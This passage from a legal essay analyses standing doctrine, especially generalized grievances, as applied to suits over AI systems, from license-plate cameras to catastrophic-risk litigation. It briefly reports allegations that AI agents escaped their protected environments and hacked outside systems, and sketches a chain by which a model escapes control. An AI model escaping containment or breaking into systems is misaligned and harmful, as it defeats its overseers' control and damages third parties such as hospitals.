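The most generous decision was *United States v. Students Challenging Regulatory Agency Procedures* (1973), usually called *SCRAP*. Law students in Washington, D.C., challenged a 2.5% surcharge on railroad freight. They argued that higher rates would discourage companies from shipping recyclable materials and lead them to use more new raw materials, causing more logging, mining and litter where the students hiked and fished. Anyone who used those places could have made the same claim. The Court let the students sue, reasoning that if widespread harm defeated standing, nobody could challenge the government actions that hurt the most people.

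The Court has since distanced itself from *SCRAP*, and in 1990 said it went to the outer limit of the law. But the students' case was weak because a long chain of events separated a freight bill from a littered park. The Court's reasoning that an injury can support standing even when many people share it has lasted better.

The Court explained that reasoning more carefully in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998). Several voters believed that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying organization, was a "political committee" under federal election law, which would require it to disclose information about its donors and spending. They sued after the commission disagreed. The Court held 6–3 that the voters had standing because they lacked information that the law allegedly entitled them to and that would help them evaluate candidates.

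Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, acknowledged that every voter in the country could say the same. He observed that when the Court had turned away generalized grievances, the harm had been abstract as well as widely shared, such as harm to a common interest in seeing the law obeyed. The two features often occur together, but a concrete harm can count as an injury however many people suffer it.

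In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), decided four weeks after *Lance*, the shared harm was climate change. The Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts, which owns a good deal of coastal land, showed that rising seas had already begun to cover some of it. Justice Stevens wrote for the five-justice majority that the state's loss was no smaller because others faced similar losses, though he also relied on the special position of states. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, found harm to "humanity at large" hard to reconcile with the requirement of a particularized injury, and he compared the decision to *SCRAP*.

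Roberts's argument against causation was stronger than his argument that the injury was too widely shared, because new American cars add only a small part of the world's emissions. Losing a beach is a particular injury to its owner even if the same ocean is covering other people's beaches.

The Supreme Court took the same view of numbers in 2016, in the *Spokeo* footnote about the victims of a mass tort.

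### Testing the rule on three harms

As a working rule, whether a shared harm counts as one person's injury depends on the kind of harm, not the number of victims. A rough test is to imagine that the defendant's conduct had affected only the plaintiff. If she would still have lost something, the harm is probably her own.

Suppose a contaminated medicine makes 40,000 people ill. Each patient would be just as ill if no one else had taken it, so there are 40,000 separate injuries, and a court could hear a case about any one of them. A healthy man who never took the medicine but is appalled by the manufacturer has no injury, and he still wouldn't have one if twice as many people had fallen ill.

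A polluted river is a little harder, because the people who swim in it don't own the water. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company in South Carolina had repeatedly put more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. People who lived nearby said they would have fished, swum or picnicked there if they hadn't been worried about the pollution. The Court found that they had standing because this worry had kept them from using the river, even though the trial judge had found no proof that the mercury had damaged the environment. Someone in Oregon who merely cared about rivers would not have had standing. Living in the general area may not be enough either, since *Lujan* requires the plaintiff to use the part of the environment that the challenged activity affects.

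An unlawful appointment usually harms nobody in particular. In 1937 a lawyer, Albert Levitt, asked the Supreme Court to remove its newest member, Hugo Black, arguing that the Constitution had made Black ineligible. The Court refused, in *Ex parte Levitt*, because Levitt had only an interest "common to all members of the public". It is hard to imagine the appointment affecting Levitt alone, because the public holds the interest in lawfully appointed judges collectively.

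The result changes when the official has acted against the person bringing the challenge. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an administrative judge had fined an investment adviser $300,000 and banned him from the industry. The adviser argued that nobody with the proper authority had appointed the judge, and he won a new hearing. His legal argument was similar to Levitt's, but the judge whose appointment he challenged had punished him.

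### The doctors and the abortion drug

The clearest recent statement of the rule is in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision about the abortion drug mifepristone. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that believing the government is acting illegally doesn't give a citizen standing, even if the citizen also has a strong moral, ideological or policy objection. The doctors who sued had such objections, which Kavanaugh called sincere.

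The doctors therefore tried to show that the drug would affect them personally. They said that more women would arrive in emergency rooms with complications, so doctors might have to take part in abortions against their consciences, or spend time and money treating these patients instead of others. The Supreme Court answered that federal law already protected them from having to perform an abortion. It found the financial harm too speculative, and added that doctors have never been able to challenge a relaxed safety rule merely because more injured people might need treatment. (The medical associations that sued alongside them could not create an injury by spending money to oppose the drug.)

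Kavanaugh rejected the argument that these plaintiffs must have standing because otherwise perhaps nobody could challenge the FDA's decisions. Quoting *Schlesinger*, he wrote that this is "not a reason to find standing". In some disputes, there may therefore be nobody with standing to sue.

### Congressman Bost's election

*Bost*, the 2026 case about late-arriving mail-in ballots, was harder because the candidate's complaint sounded so much like a voter's. Michael Bost believed that federal law required Illinois to stop accepting ballots on election day. The voters in *Lance* had also objected that their state was breaking federal law on elections. (Bost and the other plaintiffs had originally sued as voters too, but they dropped that argument before reaching the Supreme Court.)

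Roberts, writing for five justices, thought the difference was that a candidate competes for the voters' support. If a state decided an election by flipping a coin, he wrote, the favorite and the long shot would both lose the chance to compete. An unlawful count can also damage the winner's legitimacy. Roberts suggested that a candidate could be hurt more by winning 62% of the vote under an unlawful rule that the public thinks gave her an unfair advantage than by winning 60% instead of 61%.

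He also had practical reasons. If candidates had to show that a rule might cost them the election, many would have to wait to sue until just before the vote or afterward, when court intervention does the most damage. Judges would also have to predict elections, which even professionals do badly.

Justice Barrett, joined by Justice Kagan, preferred to rely on the money the campaign spent to have people watch the extra two weeks of counting. In a 2010 case, the Court had let alfalfa farmers sue over genetically modified seeds partly because they were already paying to protect their crops from contamination. Roberts objected that under Barrett's approach, a candidate who paid poll watchers a penny could sue, while one who relied on volunteers could not.

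Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought that Bost had shown no injury of his own. She agreed that candidates have a personal interest in getting the job, so a candidate can sue over a rule that creates a substantial risk of defeat. But Bost had not alleged that late ballots would favor his opponent. His remaining interest was in a fair election, which she thought belonged at least as much to the voters. *Court holds that all candidates can challenge rules governing vote counting* (Lee, 2026) reports that she argued such candidate standing can't be distinguished from the "citizen" and "taxpayer" standing that the Court has almost always rejected.

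Jackson also cited Adolph Lyons, whom Los Angeles police had choked. She wrote that if a candidate has a sufficient interest in vote-counting rules whether or not they hurt him, then Lyons could have claimed a similar interest in the rules for police encounters. He was a resident who wanted to move around his own city, and he had already been a victim.

All nine justices accepted that a generalized grievance is not enough for standing, but they disagreed about whether Bost's grievance was generalized. Roberts's comparison to a lengthened race is persuasive about the runners, and it explains why a spectator has less to complain about. Jackson answers that voters aren't spectators, because the election is held for their benefit. She is right, but that doesn't show that the candidate's interest is the same as theirs. Her better point is that the majority never explained what Bost, a safe incumbent,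 stood to lose.

The decision might help some people who compete under an AI system. A rejected job applicant who alleges discrimination can already claim an equal-footing injury. If she instead complains that the employer used a hiring tool without a legally required safety review, she could quote Roberts's remark that competitors in other contests also suffer when someone changes the rules. The employer could quote his statement that candidates "are not common competitors in the economic marketplace", which suggests that he was thinking mainly about elections.

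### Is the line stable?

Critics object that judges can describe almost any shared harm as either abstract or concrete, depending on which result they want. The best evidence is *Richardson* and *Akins*. Richardson said he needed the CIA's budget to vote intelligently, and the voters in *Akins* said they needed a lobbying group's records for the same purpose. The Court called the first claim a generalized grievance and the second a concrete injury. Yet in either case, a citizen would have lost something even if no one else had been denied the information. Scalia, dissenting in *Akins*, thought the two cases were indistinguishable in this respect.

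Breyer replied that *Richardson* had been about taxpayers rather than voters, and that in *Akins* Congress had passed a statute to give voters this information. The second distinction is stronger, and it fits Kennedy's view in *Lujan* that Congress can define new injuries. It also explains why *Akins* and *Lujan* came out differently, since a disclosure law gives each voter information, while a consultation requirement only lets the public know that officials have consulted each other. But the plaintiff in *Richardson* relied on a constitutional clause about public records, and it is odd that a statute can give a citizen a personal interest in such records when that clause can't.

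*The Evolution of Standing and the Need for Foundational Realism* blames the justices' sympathies for inconsistent decisions on standing. It cites a 1999 article by the law professor Richard Pierce, which presented evidence that federal courts had reached opposite results on standing in cases with identical facts. The mifepristone case is a counterexample, because all five justices who had voted to overrule *Roe v. Wade* two years earlier agreed that doctors opposed to abortion could not sue. But one unanimous case doesn't refute the criticism, and the disagreement in *Bost* shows that justices who accept the same rule can apply it very differently.

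Defenders of the rule reply that without it, anyone who disagreed with the government and had a lawyer could bring a political dispute to court, where unelected judges would settle it. Kavanaugh also pointed out that waiting for an injured plaintiff gives judges a real set of facts and the political branches time to act. It also leaves the decision to sue with the people most directly affected, who may prefer not to. On this view, an imprecise line is still worth having because many cases are not close to it, such as Levitt's, which was clearly a generalized grievance, or those of people harmed by a contaminated medicine, whose injuries are clearly personal.

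This is a strong reply when a citizen objects to something Congress has left to the government's discretion. It is weaker when Congress has passed a law inviting citizens to sue, because the elected branches have then already chosen to involve the courts. Scalia answered that Congress and the President who signs the bill can't give away a duty the Constitution assigns to the presidency. Blackmun replied that a President who ignores a statute isn't performing that duty.

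The reply also needs some adjustment when the defendant is a private company. In *Lujan*, Scalia was careful to say that the injury requirement must remain "at least" in suits against the government. In *TransUnion*, Kavanaugh extended the reasoning to private defendants. He argued that choosing how aggressively to enforce the law against a company is also part of the President's job, and that an uninjured plaintiff is not accountable to voters.

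## Which challenges to widely deployed AI the bar would exclude

Someone who disapproves of a widely used AI system and someone it has hurt may make the same legal argument against it, but usually only the person it has hurt has standing to sue. The plaintiffs in each of the five pairs below differ in the facts that decide standing. Where no decided case applies, the outcomes are predictions.

The bar on generalized grievances developed in suits against the government, and the first two pairs mainly involve such suits. Someone who sues a company also needs an injury of their own. But most of the Constitution restrains only the government, so the plaintiff has to find some other law that the company has broken.

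### Army files and license plate cameras

After helping to control riots in 1967 and 1968, the US Army set up a system for gathering information about civilian political activity, much of it from newspapers and public meetings. Political activists sued, arguing that the system discouraged people from speaking freely. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a "chill" on speech that comes only from knowing the system exists is not enough to sue, and that the activists had to show an objective harm or the threat of a specific one. Otherwise, he reasoned, judges would become permanent supervisors of the executive branch, which is a job for Congress.

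Justice William Douglas pointed out in dissent that the Army's records named most of the activists or organizations they belonged to. Burger's opinion focused on the chilling effect, which he doubted these particular activists felt.

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington made a different argument about police cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. The city has 176 roadside cameras, supplied by Flock Safety. They photograph nearly every passing car, and AI software reads the license plate. The system also records features such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker. Police can search the pictures for 21 days. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times.

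In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), Schmidt and Arrington argued that the city's use of cameras to track their cars was a search without a warrant, which the Fourth Amendment generally forbids. Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia divided the system into two steps. The plaintiffs had standing to challenge the first, in which the cameras take and store pictures, because the cameras were recording their cars and would keep doing so. They had no standing to challenge the second, in which an officer looks up a car in the database. Both sides agreed that the police had never looked up either plaintiff outside the lawsuit, and that neither plaintiff expected them to.

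Norfolk argued that nobody suffers an injury until an officer looks at what the cameras recorded. Davis disagreed, citing a 2017 Fourth Circuit decision that let the owner of Wikipedia challenge the government's alleged interception and copying of its communications. He was also untroubled by the number of people in the same position, and remarked that the system records "countless citizens" who have done nothing more than drive. In the Facebook advertising case, Rushing worried that millions of users could make the same claim as Opiotennione, whereas the cameras had done something to each of these drivers individually.

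A Norfolk resident who doesn't drive but dislikes living in a city full of cameras would probably have no standing. She is in the position Burger described, because she knows about the system and objects to it. If she buys a car and drives past the cameras every day, she has the same injury as Schmidt and Arrington. To also challenge the searches of the database, she would need evidence that officers had looked up her plate or were likely to, for example because her car was on a list that triggers an alert.

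*Laird* and *Schmidt* are hard to reconcile on their facts, since the Army in *Laird* also had files on particular people. The best explanation is that the plaintiffs made different legal claims. The activists in *Laird* said that the files would make people afraid to speak, so their claim depended on someone being afraid. Schmidt and Arrington said that the recording itself was unlawful, and it had already happened. A protester whose face was scanned by police at a march would therefore have a stronger argument for standing if they challenged the scan rather than its effect on future marches.

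That approach brings the question of injury very close to the merits. In an earlier ruling in the case, *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2025), Davis said he could not finally decide whether the two drivers were injured without deciding whether the cameras were searching them. He let the suit continue so that both sides could gather evidence. By 2026 he was treating the questions separately, and he told the city that its argument about photographs taken on public streets concerned the merits, not standing.

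The city won on the merits. The 176 cameras stand in only 75 places across the city's 66 square miles. On days when the cameras caught Schmidt or Arrington more than once, the pictures were typically taken about 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart. Davis held that this did not track the whole of a person's movements, though he warned that a larger system might. The Record reported that the Institute for Justice, which represents the two drivers, said it would appeal.

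At Davis's second step, Ruth, whose license photo the police compare with pictures of suspects, is arguably better off than Schmidt and Arrington were. Every face search uses her photo, whereas an officer in Norfolk searches for a particular car, and that search may never use anyone else's record in a way they could object to. A judge might answer that a comparison no officer ever sees is closer to storage than to a search. Even then, Davis's ruling on the first step would give her some support.

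### An agency that automates its decisions

Suppose a state agency uses software to decide how many hours of paid home care a disabled person receives, and skips a public comment period that federal law requires. Paul has read about the software and thinks it is illegal. Marta receives home care, and the software has cut her hours from 40 a week to 25.

Paul almost certainly lacks standing. His complaint is that the agency should obey the law, which was the conservation groups' remaining complaint in *Lujan* after the Court rejected their members' travel plans as proof of injury. His engineering experience doesn't give him standing, and neither does paying taxes that help fund the software.

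Marta has lost 15 hours of care a week. Like someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam, she can also challenge the skipped procedure. Unlike Lyons, she faces continuing harm, so she can ask for an injunction restoring her hours.

A third recipient, still on 40 hours, might be able to sue before any cut to her hours. If the agency has announced that it will run the software on everyone in January, and its own test of the software cut the hours of one recipient in three, she faces a large risk of a cut at a known time. Without the announcement and the test results, she would only be guessing that her hours might be cut.

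A Michigan case involved the stronger kind of plaintiff. From 2013 to 2015, the state used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and then seized tax refunds and wages. A later state review found that about 93% of the accusations the system made without human involvement were wrong. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the federal appeals court for Michigan let several of the accused pursue claims that officials had denied them due process, the fair procedure the Constitution requires before the government takes someone's property. The judges were mainly deciding whether the officials had immunity. People whose tax refunds were seized have lost money, so they don't need a theory of intangible harm to show injury.

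Paul would probably lack standing to sue over an agency's failure to publish an AI assessment. *Akins* let voters sue for records that a statute entitled them to, and some laws require agencies to publish assessments of their computer systems. But in 2019 the D.C. Circuit rejected the Electronic Privacy Information Center's attempt to make the government publish a privacy assessment before asking about citizenship on the census. The court held that Congress had required such assessments to protect the people whose data the government collects, not to inform the public at large, and that the group had not shown a harm of that kind to its members. Paul would do better to request particular documents under the Freedom of Information Act, because he could sue if the agency refused.

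### A faked candidate

Shortly before a mayoral election, someone uses an AI video generator to make a video of a candidate, Elena, taking a bribe. George, a voter, sues the company that runs the generator because the video is corrupting the election.

George's claim would probably fail. Every voter in the city has the same interest in an honest campaign, and he doesn't say the video changed anything for him. Elena has a personal injury because the video shows her committing a crime she did not commit. Like other people whom AI systems have falsely described, she would compare her injury to defamation or the unauthorized use of her likeness. Her case for standing is stronger because people have watched the video. She may still have trouble on the merits if the company only supplied the tool and someone else chose what to make.

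Some voters' claims to standing fall between George's and Elena's. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Voters who had received the calls joined the League of Women Voters in a federal suit against the political consultant responsible and companies involved in transmitting the calls. As well as alleging harm to democracy, these voters complained that they had each answered a phone and heard a deceptive message about their own vote. Courts have often compared unwanted calls with intrusion upon seclusion. George would have a stronger case than these voters if he had received a message giving him the wrong election date and had missed the vote because of it.

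Suppose the fake video shows a popular governor endorsing Elena, and her opponent sues. He could try to rely on *Bost*, which let a candidate challenge a state's vote-counting rules whether or not they hurt his chances, but a false video doesn't change how officials count votes. A court would more likely ask him for evidence that he lost votes or donations because of the video, or spent money answering it.

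Standing also depends on whom the plaintiff sues. If George sued the state for failing to prosecute whoever made the video, he would face a separate line of Supreme Court decisions holding that a private citizen generally has no legally recognized interest in whether the government prosecutes somebody else. Those decisions would probably apply to Elena as well.

### Losing work to software

A translator who fears that AI will take her job has a more personal stake than most plaintiffs with a generalized grievance, but she would have difficulty showing that the loss is imminent. A forecast that a third of translators will lose their work within five years doesn't establish whether she will be among them or which company's product will replace her.

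In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii rejected an even broader version of this argument. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate who lives in Hawaii, alleged that many of the state's professional jobs "could face significant disruption or elimination". Judge Jill Otake thought this too speculative, and she italicized "could" along with the "may" and "might" in Hunt's other allegations.

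If the translator's employer tells her that software will replace her department on March 1, the harm is imminent and she has standing. But like the shopkeeper who lost customers to a cheaper rival, she has no case unless a law or a contract is being broken, because replacing workers with software is generally legal.

In a hypothetical warehouse, software tracks how fast people work and automatically fires anyone who falls below a target. It counts every absence from the floor as idleness, so Victor is fired for taking the breaks he needs to manage his diabetes. He has standing to sue because he lost his wages, the software caused the loss, and a court can order his employer to pay him. To win, he also needs to show that his dismissal was unlawful, and disability law gives him a claim. Coworkers who are meeting the target may object to the system just as strongly, but they haven't lost anything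 because of it yet.

Public employees have an extra argument, because the government must usually give them due process before taking away a job they have a right to keep. Houston teachers made this argument after their school district began judging them partly by scores from a private company's secret algorithm. In 2017, a federal judge let their due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. A worker at a private warehouse could not make that argument against their employer.

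### A suit to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii

Hunt's concerns went beyond jobs. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he cited a 2023 statement, signed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that compared the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After trying for two years to get AI safety bills through the Hawaii legislature, Hunt asked the federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures it had itself recommended.

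In September 2025, Otake dismissed the suit for lack of standing. She found the harms speculative. She also held that they were not particularized, because Hunt had not shown that they would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. Hunt said that his expertise in AI safety set him apart, but Otake replied that expertise does not give anyone a personal stake. She quoted *Johnson v. Weinberger*, a 1988 Ninth Circuit decision in which a computer specialist had sued the Secretary of Defense because he feared that a computer error could launch nuclear missiles. The judges considered his professional insight irrelevant to standing.

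She also quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a proposed class action in California over the use of personal data to train AI. The complaint included long passages on the dangers of AI and more than three pages on copyright, although the plaintiffs made no copyright claim. Judge Vince Chhabria told them they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", according to a news report republished by ciplawyer.cn (2024).

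Chhabria dismissed the case because the complaint was so long and full of distractions that he could hardly tell whether the legal claims were adequate. He did not dismiss it for lack of standing, although his criticism sounds like a ruling on generalized grievances. Federal rules require a "short and plain statement" of the claim. Law360's *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024) likewise describes a judge who objected to a lengthy complaint. Someone whose data a company has taken may have an injury that supports standing but obscure it with two hundred pages about the future of humanity.

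Otake let Hunt rewrite his complaint because Hunt could conceivably describe an injury that met the test. Hunt filed a new version and again asked for an injunction. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reported that on October 9, 2025, Otake ordered OpenAI to respond.

### Is everyone's death one person's injury?

The harms Otake listed in her first opinion were to Hawaii's jobs, tourism, language, culture and politics, most of which belong to the community. She did not discuss whether Hunt's own death in a catastrophe would be a personal injury.

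There is a strong argument that a danger to everyone would still injure each person individually. The contaminated medicine injured each of its 40,000 victims separately, and the same reasoning applies to a danger with eight billion victims. Each person would lose their own life, not a share of a public good, and the plaintiff's injury would be the same if she were the only victim. *Akins* and the *Spokeo* footnote on mass torts both support her. Otake's remark that Hunt had to be affected differently from his neighbors is hard to reconcile with those decisions, if she meant it as a general rule. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the state didn't have to show that it was losing its coast differently from other places.

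If a danger became a generalized grievance once it threatened everybody, a company whose product endangered one town could be sued by the residents, but it could defeat everyone's standing by making the product dangerous enough to threaten all of humanity.

An earlier doomsday case suggests that courts may not need the generalized-grievance rule to dismiss such suits. In 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Honolulu to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that they feared might create a black hole and swallow the Earth. The trial judge found she lacked jurisdiction, partly because the United States had paid only a small share of the cost, according to ABA Journal's *Judge Tosses Doomsday Lawsuit for Lack of Jurisdiction*. On appeal in 2010, the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner lacked standing because his fear was speculative and the American government did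 not control the collider, but it did not say that the harm he feared was too widely shared to support standing.

Someone who sues to stop the training of advanced AI models would probably lose for similar reasons. The generalized-grievance bar should exclude her if she objects that the companies are reckless or that the public never consented, but not if she says the models will kill her. In that case, she would still have to meet the rest of the standing test.

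### Imminence, causation and remedy

She has one advantage over Ruth on imminence. Ruth's own risk was far smaller than the risk to the city as a whole, but an event that kills everyone also kills the plaintiff, so her own risk equals the risk of the event. If a judge accepted that a company's models had a 1% chance of causing human extinction within ten years, each plaintiff would have a 1% chance of dying that way, which is 2,000 times the cancer risk that was enough for the Natural Resources Defense Council. She would also have no trouble naming a victim, unlike the environmental groups in *Summers*.

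It is harder to persuade a judge to accept any such number, though statements by the companies' own executives offer some help. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. But that figure includes outcomes other than extinction, isn't limited to Anthropic's models, and has no date attached. It is also a forecast. At the start of a case, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, but not that someone's forecast is correct.

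*Clapper* is the company's best precedent. The company could argue that the plaintiff dies only if a future model is capable enough to kill everyone, it escapes control or falls into the wrong hands, the safeguards fail, and no government steps in. Several of these steps depend on decisions that other people have not made. The plaintiff could answer that the first steps are no longer hypothetical. According to the groups' complaint, hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. This makes a loss of control easier to predict, although much more would have to happen before one led to extinction.

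In a suit based on catastrophic risk, both sides would call experts. The probability of a catastrophe would be the central fact, so a judge could not easily treat it as a side issue. At the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI in April 2026, the federal judge did not let an AI expert, Stuart Russell, testify about extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), but that dispute was about the company's obligations as a charity.

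A plaintiff might also argue that courts should relax the imminence requirement for extinction, because nobody could sue afterward. Lyons could still claim damages, but after an extinction there would be no courts to award them. Judges have long been willing to prevent harm that money can't repair, and a rule that multiplied probability by severity, as Sand proposes, would strongly favor the plaintiff. But the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that the lack of a suitable plaintiff is not a reason to find standing. The severity of the harm is a good reason to accept a smaller probability, but the plaintiff should still have to show one.

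Causation is easier to show against a whole industry than against one company. If five developers are building similar models, a plaintiff who sues one of them can't say whose model would kill her. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* to argue that a court could act against a major contributor to a problem even if other contributors remained. Otake answered that Congress had specifically authorized Massachusetts's challenge but nothing like Hunt's.

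She was more troubled by the remedy. An order against OpenAI would have left other companies free to offer similar systems in Hawaii, and Hunt had not explained how it would make him safer. A wider order would partly meet this objection, but it would not bind developers in China, and a defendant could argue that stopping the more careful companies would leave development to less careful ones. The plaintiff could cite *Diamond Alternative Energy* to argue that some reduction in the danger is enough. Experts disagree about whether a pause by American companies would reduce it, and the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

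OpenAI also argued that Hunt's case raised a "political question", meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. A court can refuse to hear a case on this ground even if the plaintiff has standing. Otake did not rule on this argument.

### The suit filed in November 2026

The four nonprofits avoided most of these obstacles by suing in a California state court, where Article III does not apply. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12, 2026. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from researching such systems autonomously. They argue that the companies are violating California's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. As of November 13,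 no court had ruled on the claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

They have also improved on Hunt's answer about the remedy by naming five developers, but that wouldn't solve the imminence problem if the case ever reached a federal court.

Victims of incidents like those in the groups' complaint would have a much easier time establishing standing. The groups say that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. Suppose an agent breaks into the computers of an Ohio hospital, which has to cancel operations for two days and spend $400,000 on repairs. The hospital could sue for the money without alleging any risk to humanity, even though it never used the agent or dealt with its developer.

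To get an injunction, the hospital would have to show that another attack was likely. Three intrusions in a month by the same company's agents, with the flaw still unrepaired, would be good evidence. The judge might then order the developer to keep those agents off the internet until it had fixed the flaw. An order to stop training more advanced models would be much harder to justify, because a plaintiff needs standing for each form of relief, and the hospital's injury came from agents that already exist.

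## Organizations, class actions and states suing for those affected

A tenant who lost an apartment because of a faulty score often won't hire a lawyer, unlike a hospital that has spent $400,000 on repairs. She may never hear about the score, and a lawyer could cost more than she would recover. An advocacy group or the state's attorney general may be able to sue instead, or a class action may include her claim. Federal courts have recently made it much harder for advocacy groups to bring such suits.

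### Testers and a housing counselor

Paul Coles, a Black man, tried to rent an apartment from Havens Realty in a suburb of Richmond, Virginia, and the company allegedly lied that it had none. A local nonprofit, Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME), had sent the company two of its employees as testers, people who pose as customers to find out whether a business discriminates. Havens allegedly told the Black tester, Coleman, that it had no apartments, but told the white tester, Willis, about vacancies.

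In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Coleman had standing because the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about whether housing is available. The company had lied to her, even though she didn't want an apartment and may well have expected the lie. Willis had no standing as a tester because he had been told the truth. The organization HOME could sue in its own name because the company's practices had allegedly drained its resources and impaired its counseling and referral service for people looking for homes.

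Testers work well for checking software that answers questions. Suppose two testers ask a landlord's leasing chatbot about the same apartment, using names that suggest different races, and the chatbot tells only one of them that the apartment is taken. That tester's claim would be much like Coleman's. Testing helps less with software that silently scores applicants, because a score is not a statement about whether an apartment is available.

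Since *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*, some lawyers have doubted that a lie is still a concrete injury to a tester who loses nothing by it. The Supreme Court agreed to consider a related question in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), where a disabled woman had sued hotels for leaving accessibility information off their websites, though she had no plans to visit them. She dropped her suits and the Court dismissed the case as moot, so *Havens* remains binding. In 2025 a landlord argued that the newer, stricter rules for organizations should also apply to individuals in housing cases, but the Western District of Tennessee disagreed.

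### Money spent on opposing a product

Those stricter rules come from the 2024 mifepristone case. Many lower courts had interpreted *Havens* to mean that an organization could sue whenever the defendant's conduct frustrated its mission and led it to spend money in response. The medical associations that sued over mifepristone relied on that interpretation. They had paid for their own studies of the drug, petitioned the FDA and run public education campaigns, diverting resources from other priorities.

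The Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". Otherwise, Kavanaugh wrote, any group in America could challenge almost any federal policy it disliked by spending a dollar to oppose it. He described *Havens* as an unusual case about interference with a service HOME already provided, and compared HOME to a retailer that received defective goods from a manufacturer.

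The Connecticut Fair Housing Center and Carmen Arroyo sued CoreLogic after a landlord received a CrimSAFE report on Arroyo's son and rejected him. In 2020 the trial judge found that the center had standing because it had revised its training sessions to cover criminal-record screening and CoreLogic's policies. At trial, a former director testified about the resources the center had devoted to the issue and the work it had put aside.

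That theory no longer worked when the Second Circuit decided *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2026). Judge Menashi called the case "indistinguishable" from the mifepristone case. At oral argument, the center had identified its injuries as "frustration of mission and diversion of resources". Menashi contrasted the center's advocacy and informational programs with HOME's counseling service.

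That contrast is open to question. According to the same opinion, the center helped Arroyo file a complaint with a state civil rights agency and telephoned CoreLogic for her when she was trying to get her son's file. This looks much like counseling. But the center based its case on its spending rather than on evidence that CrimSAFE had made its help to tenants less effective.

The ruling removed the center from the case and left nobody to make the claim about African American applicants, because the center had brought that claim and Arroyo is Hispanic. The center had tried to withdraw five months after the oral argument, but the judges refused, noting that other courts deny such requests when a party may be trying to avoid a precedent.

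In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit overruled its own generous precedents on when organizations can sue, in *Arizona Alliance for Retired Americans v. Kristin K. Mayes*. Three groups that register or educate voters had challenged an Arizona law on canceling old registrations, saying they would have to spend time asking voters about past registrations and helping to cancel them. The court held that the groups had not clearly shown any interference with their work. They had standing to challenge another provision, which made it a felony to give certain people a "mechanism for voting", because the state might prosecute them under it.

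### What an organization would have to show now

In a hypothetical case, a counseling center finds apartments for about 30 families a month. The county's largest landlord then installs a chatbot that falsely tells the center's counselors that apartments are taken whenever a client has a Hispanic surname. Placements fall to 20 a month. This is very close to *Havens*, because the counselors need accurate information to do their work and the landlord is giving them false information. The center should bring evidence of the false answers and the lost placements, not of what it spent campaigning against the chatbot.

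If the landlord instead buys biased screening software that rejects the center's clients, and placements fall to 20 as a result, the center has a harder case. It again finds fewer homes, but nobody has lied to its staff. The landlord would argue that the rejected families were injured, not the center. It could cite a ruling described in 600 Camp's *Organizational Injury Standing*, in which two legal services nonprofits could not challenge a Texas immigration law because the state could enforce it only against other people.

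The rule can also work against a center that copes well. If it hires another counselor for $60,000 and keeps placements at 30, its service looks unharmed, and a judge may treat the salary as money it chose to spend. The center could answer that it now pays 50 percent more for the same result. That seems close enough to a retailer's loss from defective goods to deserve consideration, but after *CoreLogic* a court in Connecticut might well reject the argument.

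### Who else would notice?

A rejected tenant sees only their own rejection, but a group that hears from 200 rejected tenants may notice that most of them are Black and that the same software screened them all. Disparate impact appears only in totals like these, so a rule that keeps such groups out of court may leave a biased system unchallenged. The *Community Groups Fair Housing Agencies and Public Interest Organizations Amicus Brief* (2024) argued that an earlier ruling in the Arizona case departed from *Havens*.

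The Supreme Court has said that the lack of another plaintiff doesn't create standing. A group also doesn't suffer an injury just by noticing one, but if it finds a pattern, it can look for a victim and support her case. The Connecticut center also did this, and one of its lawyers worked on Arroyo's appeal.

That is a reasonable answer when the group can find a willing plaintiff, but an individual's case is less dependable. The plaintiff may settle, move away or care more about compensation than about changing the software. Her claim may also cover less than the group has discovered, as happened with the African American applicants in Connecticut.

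### Naming an injured member

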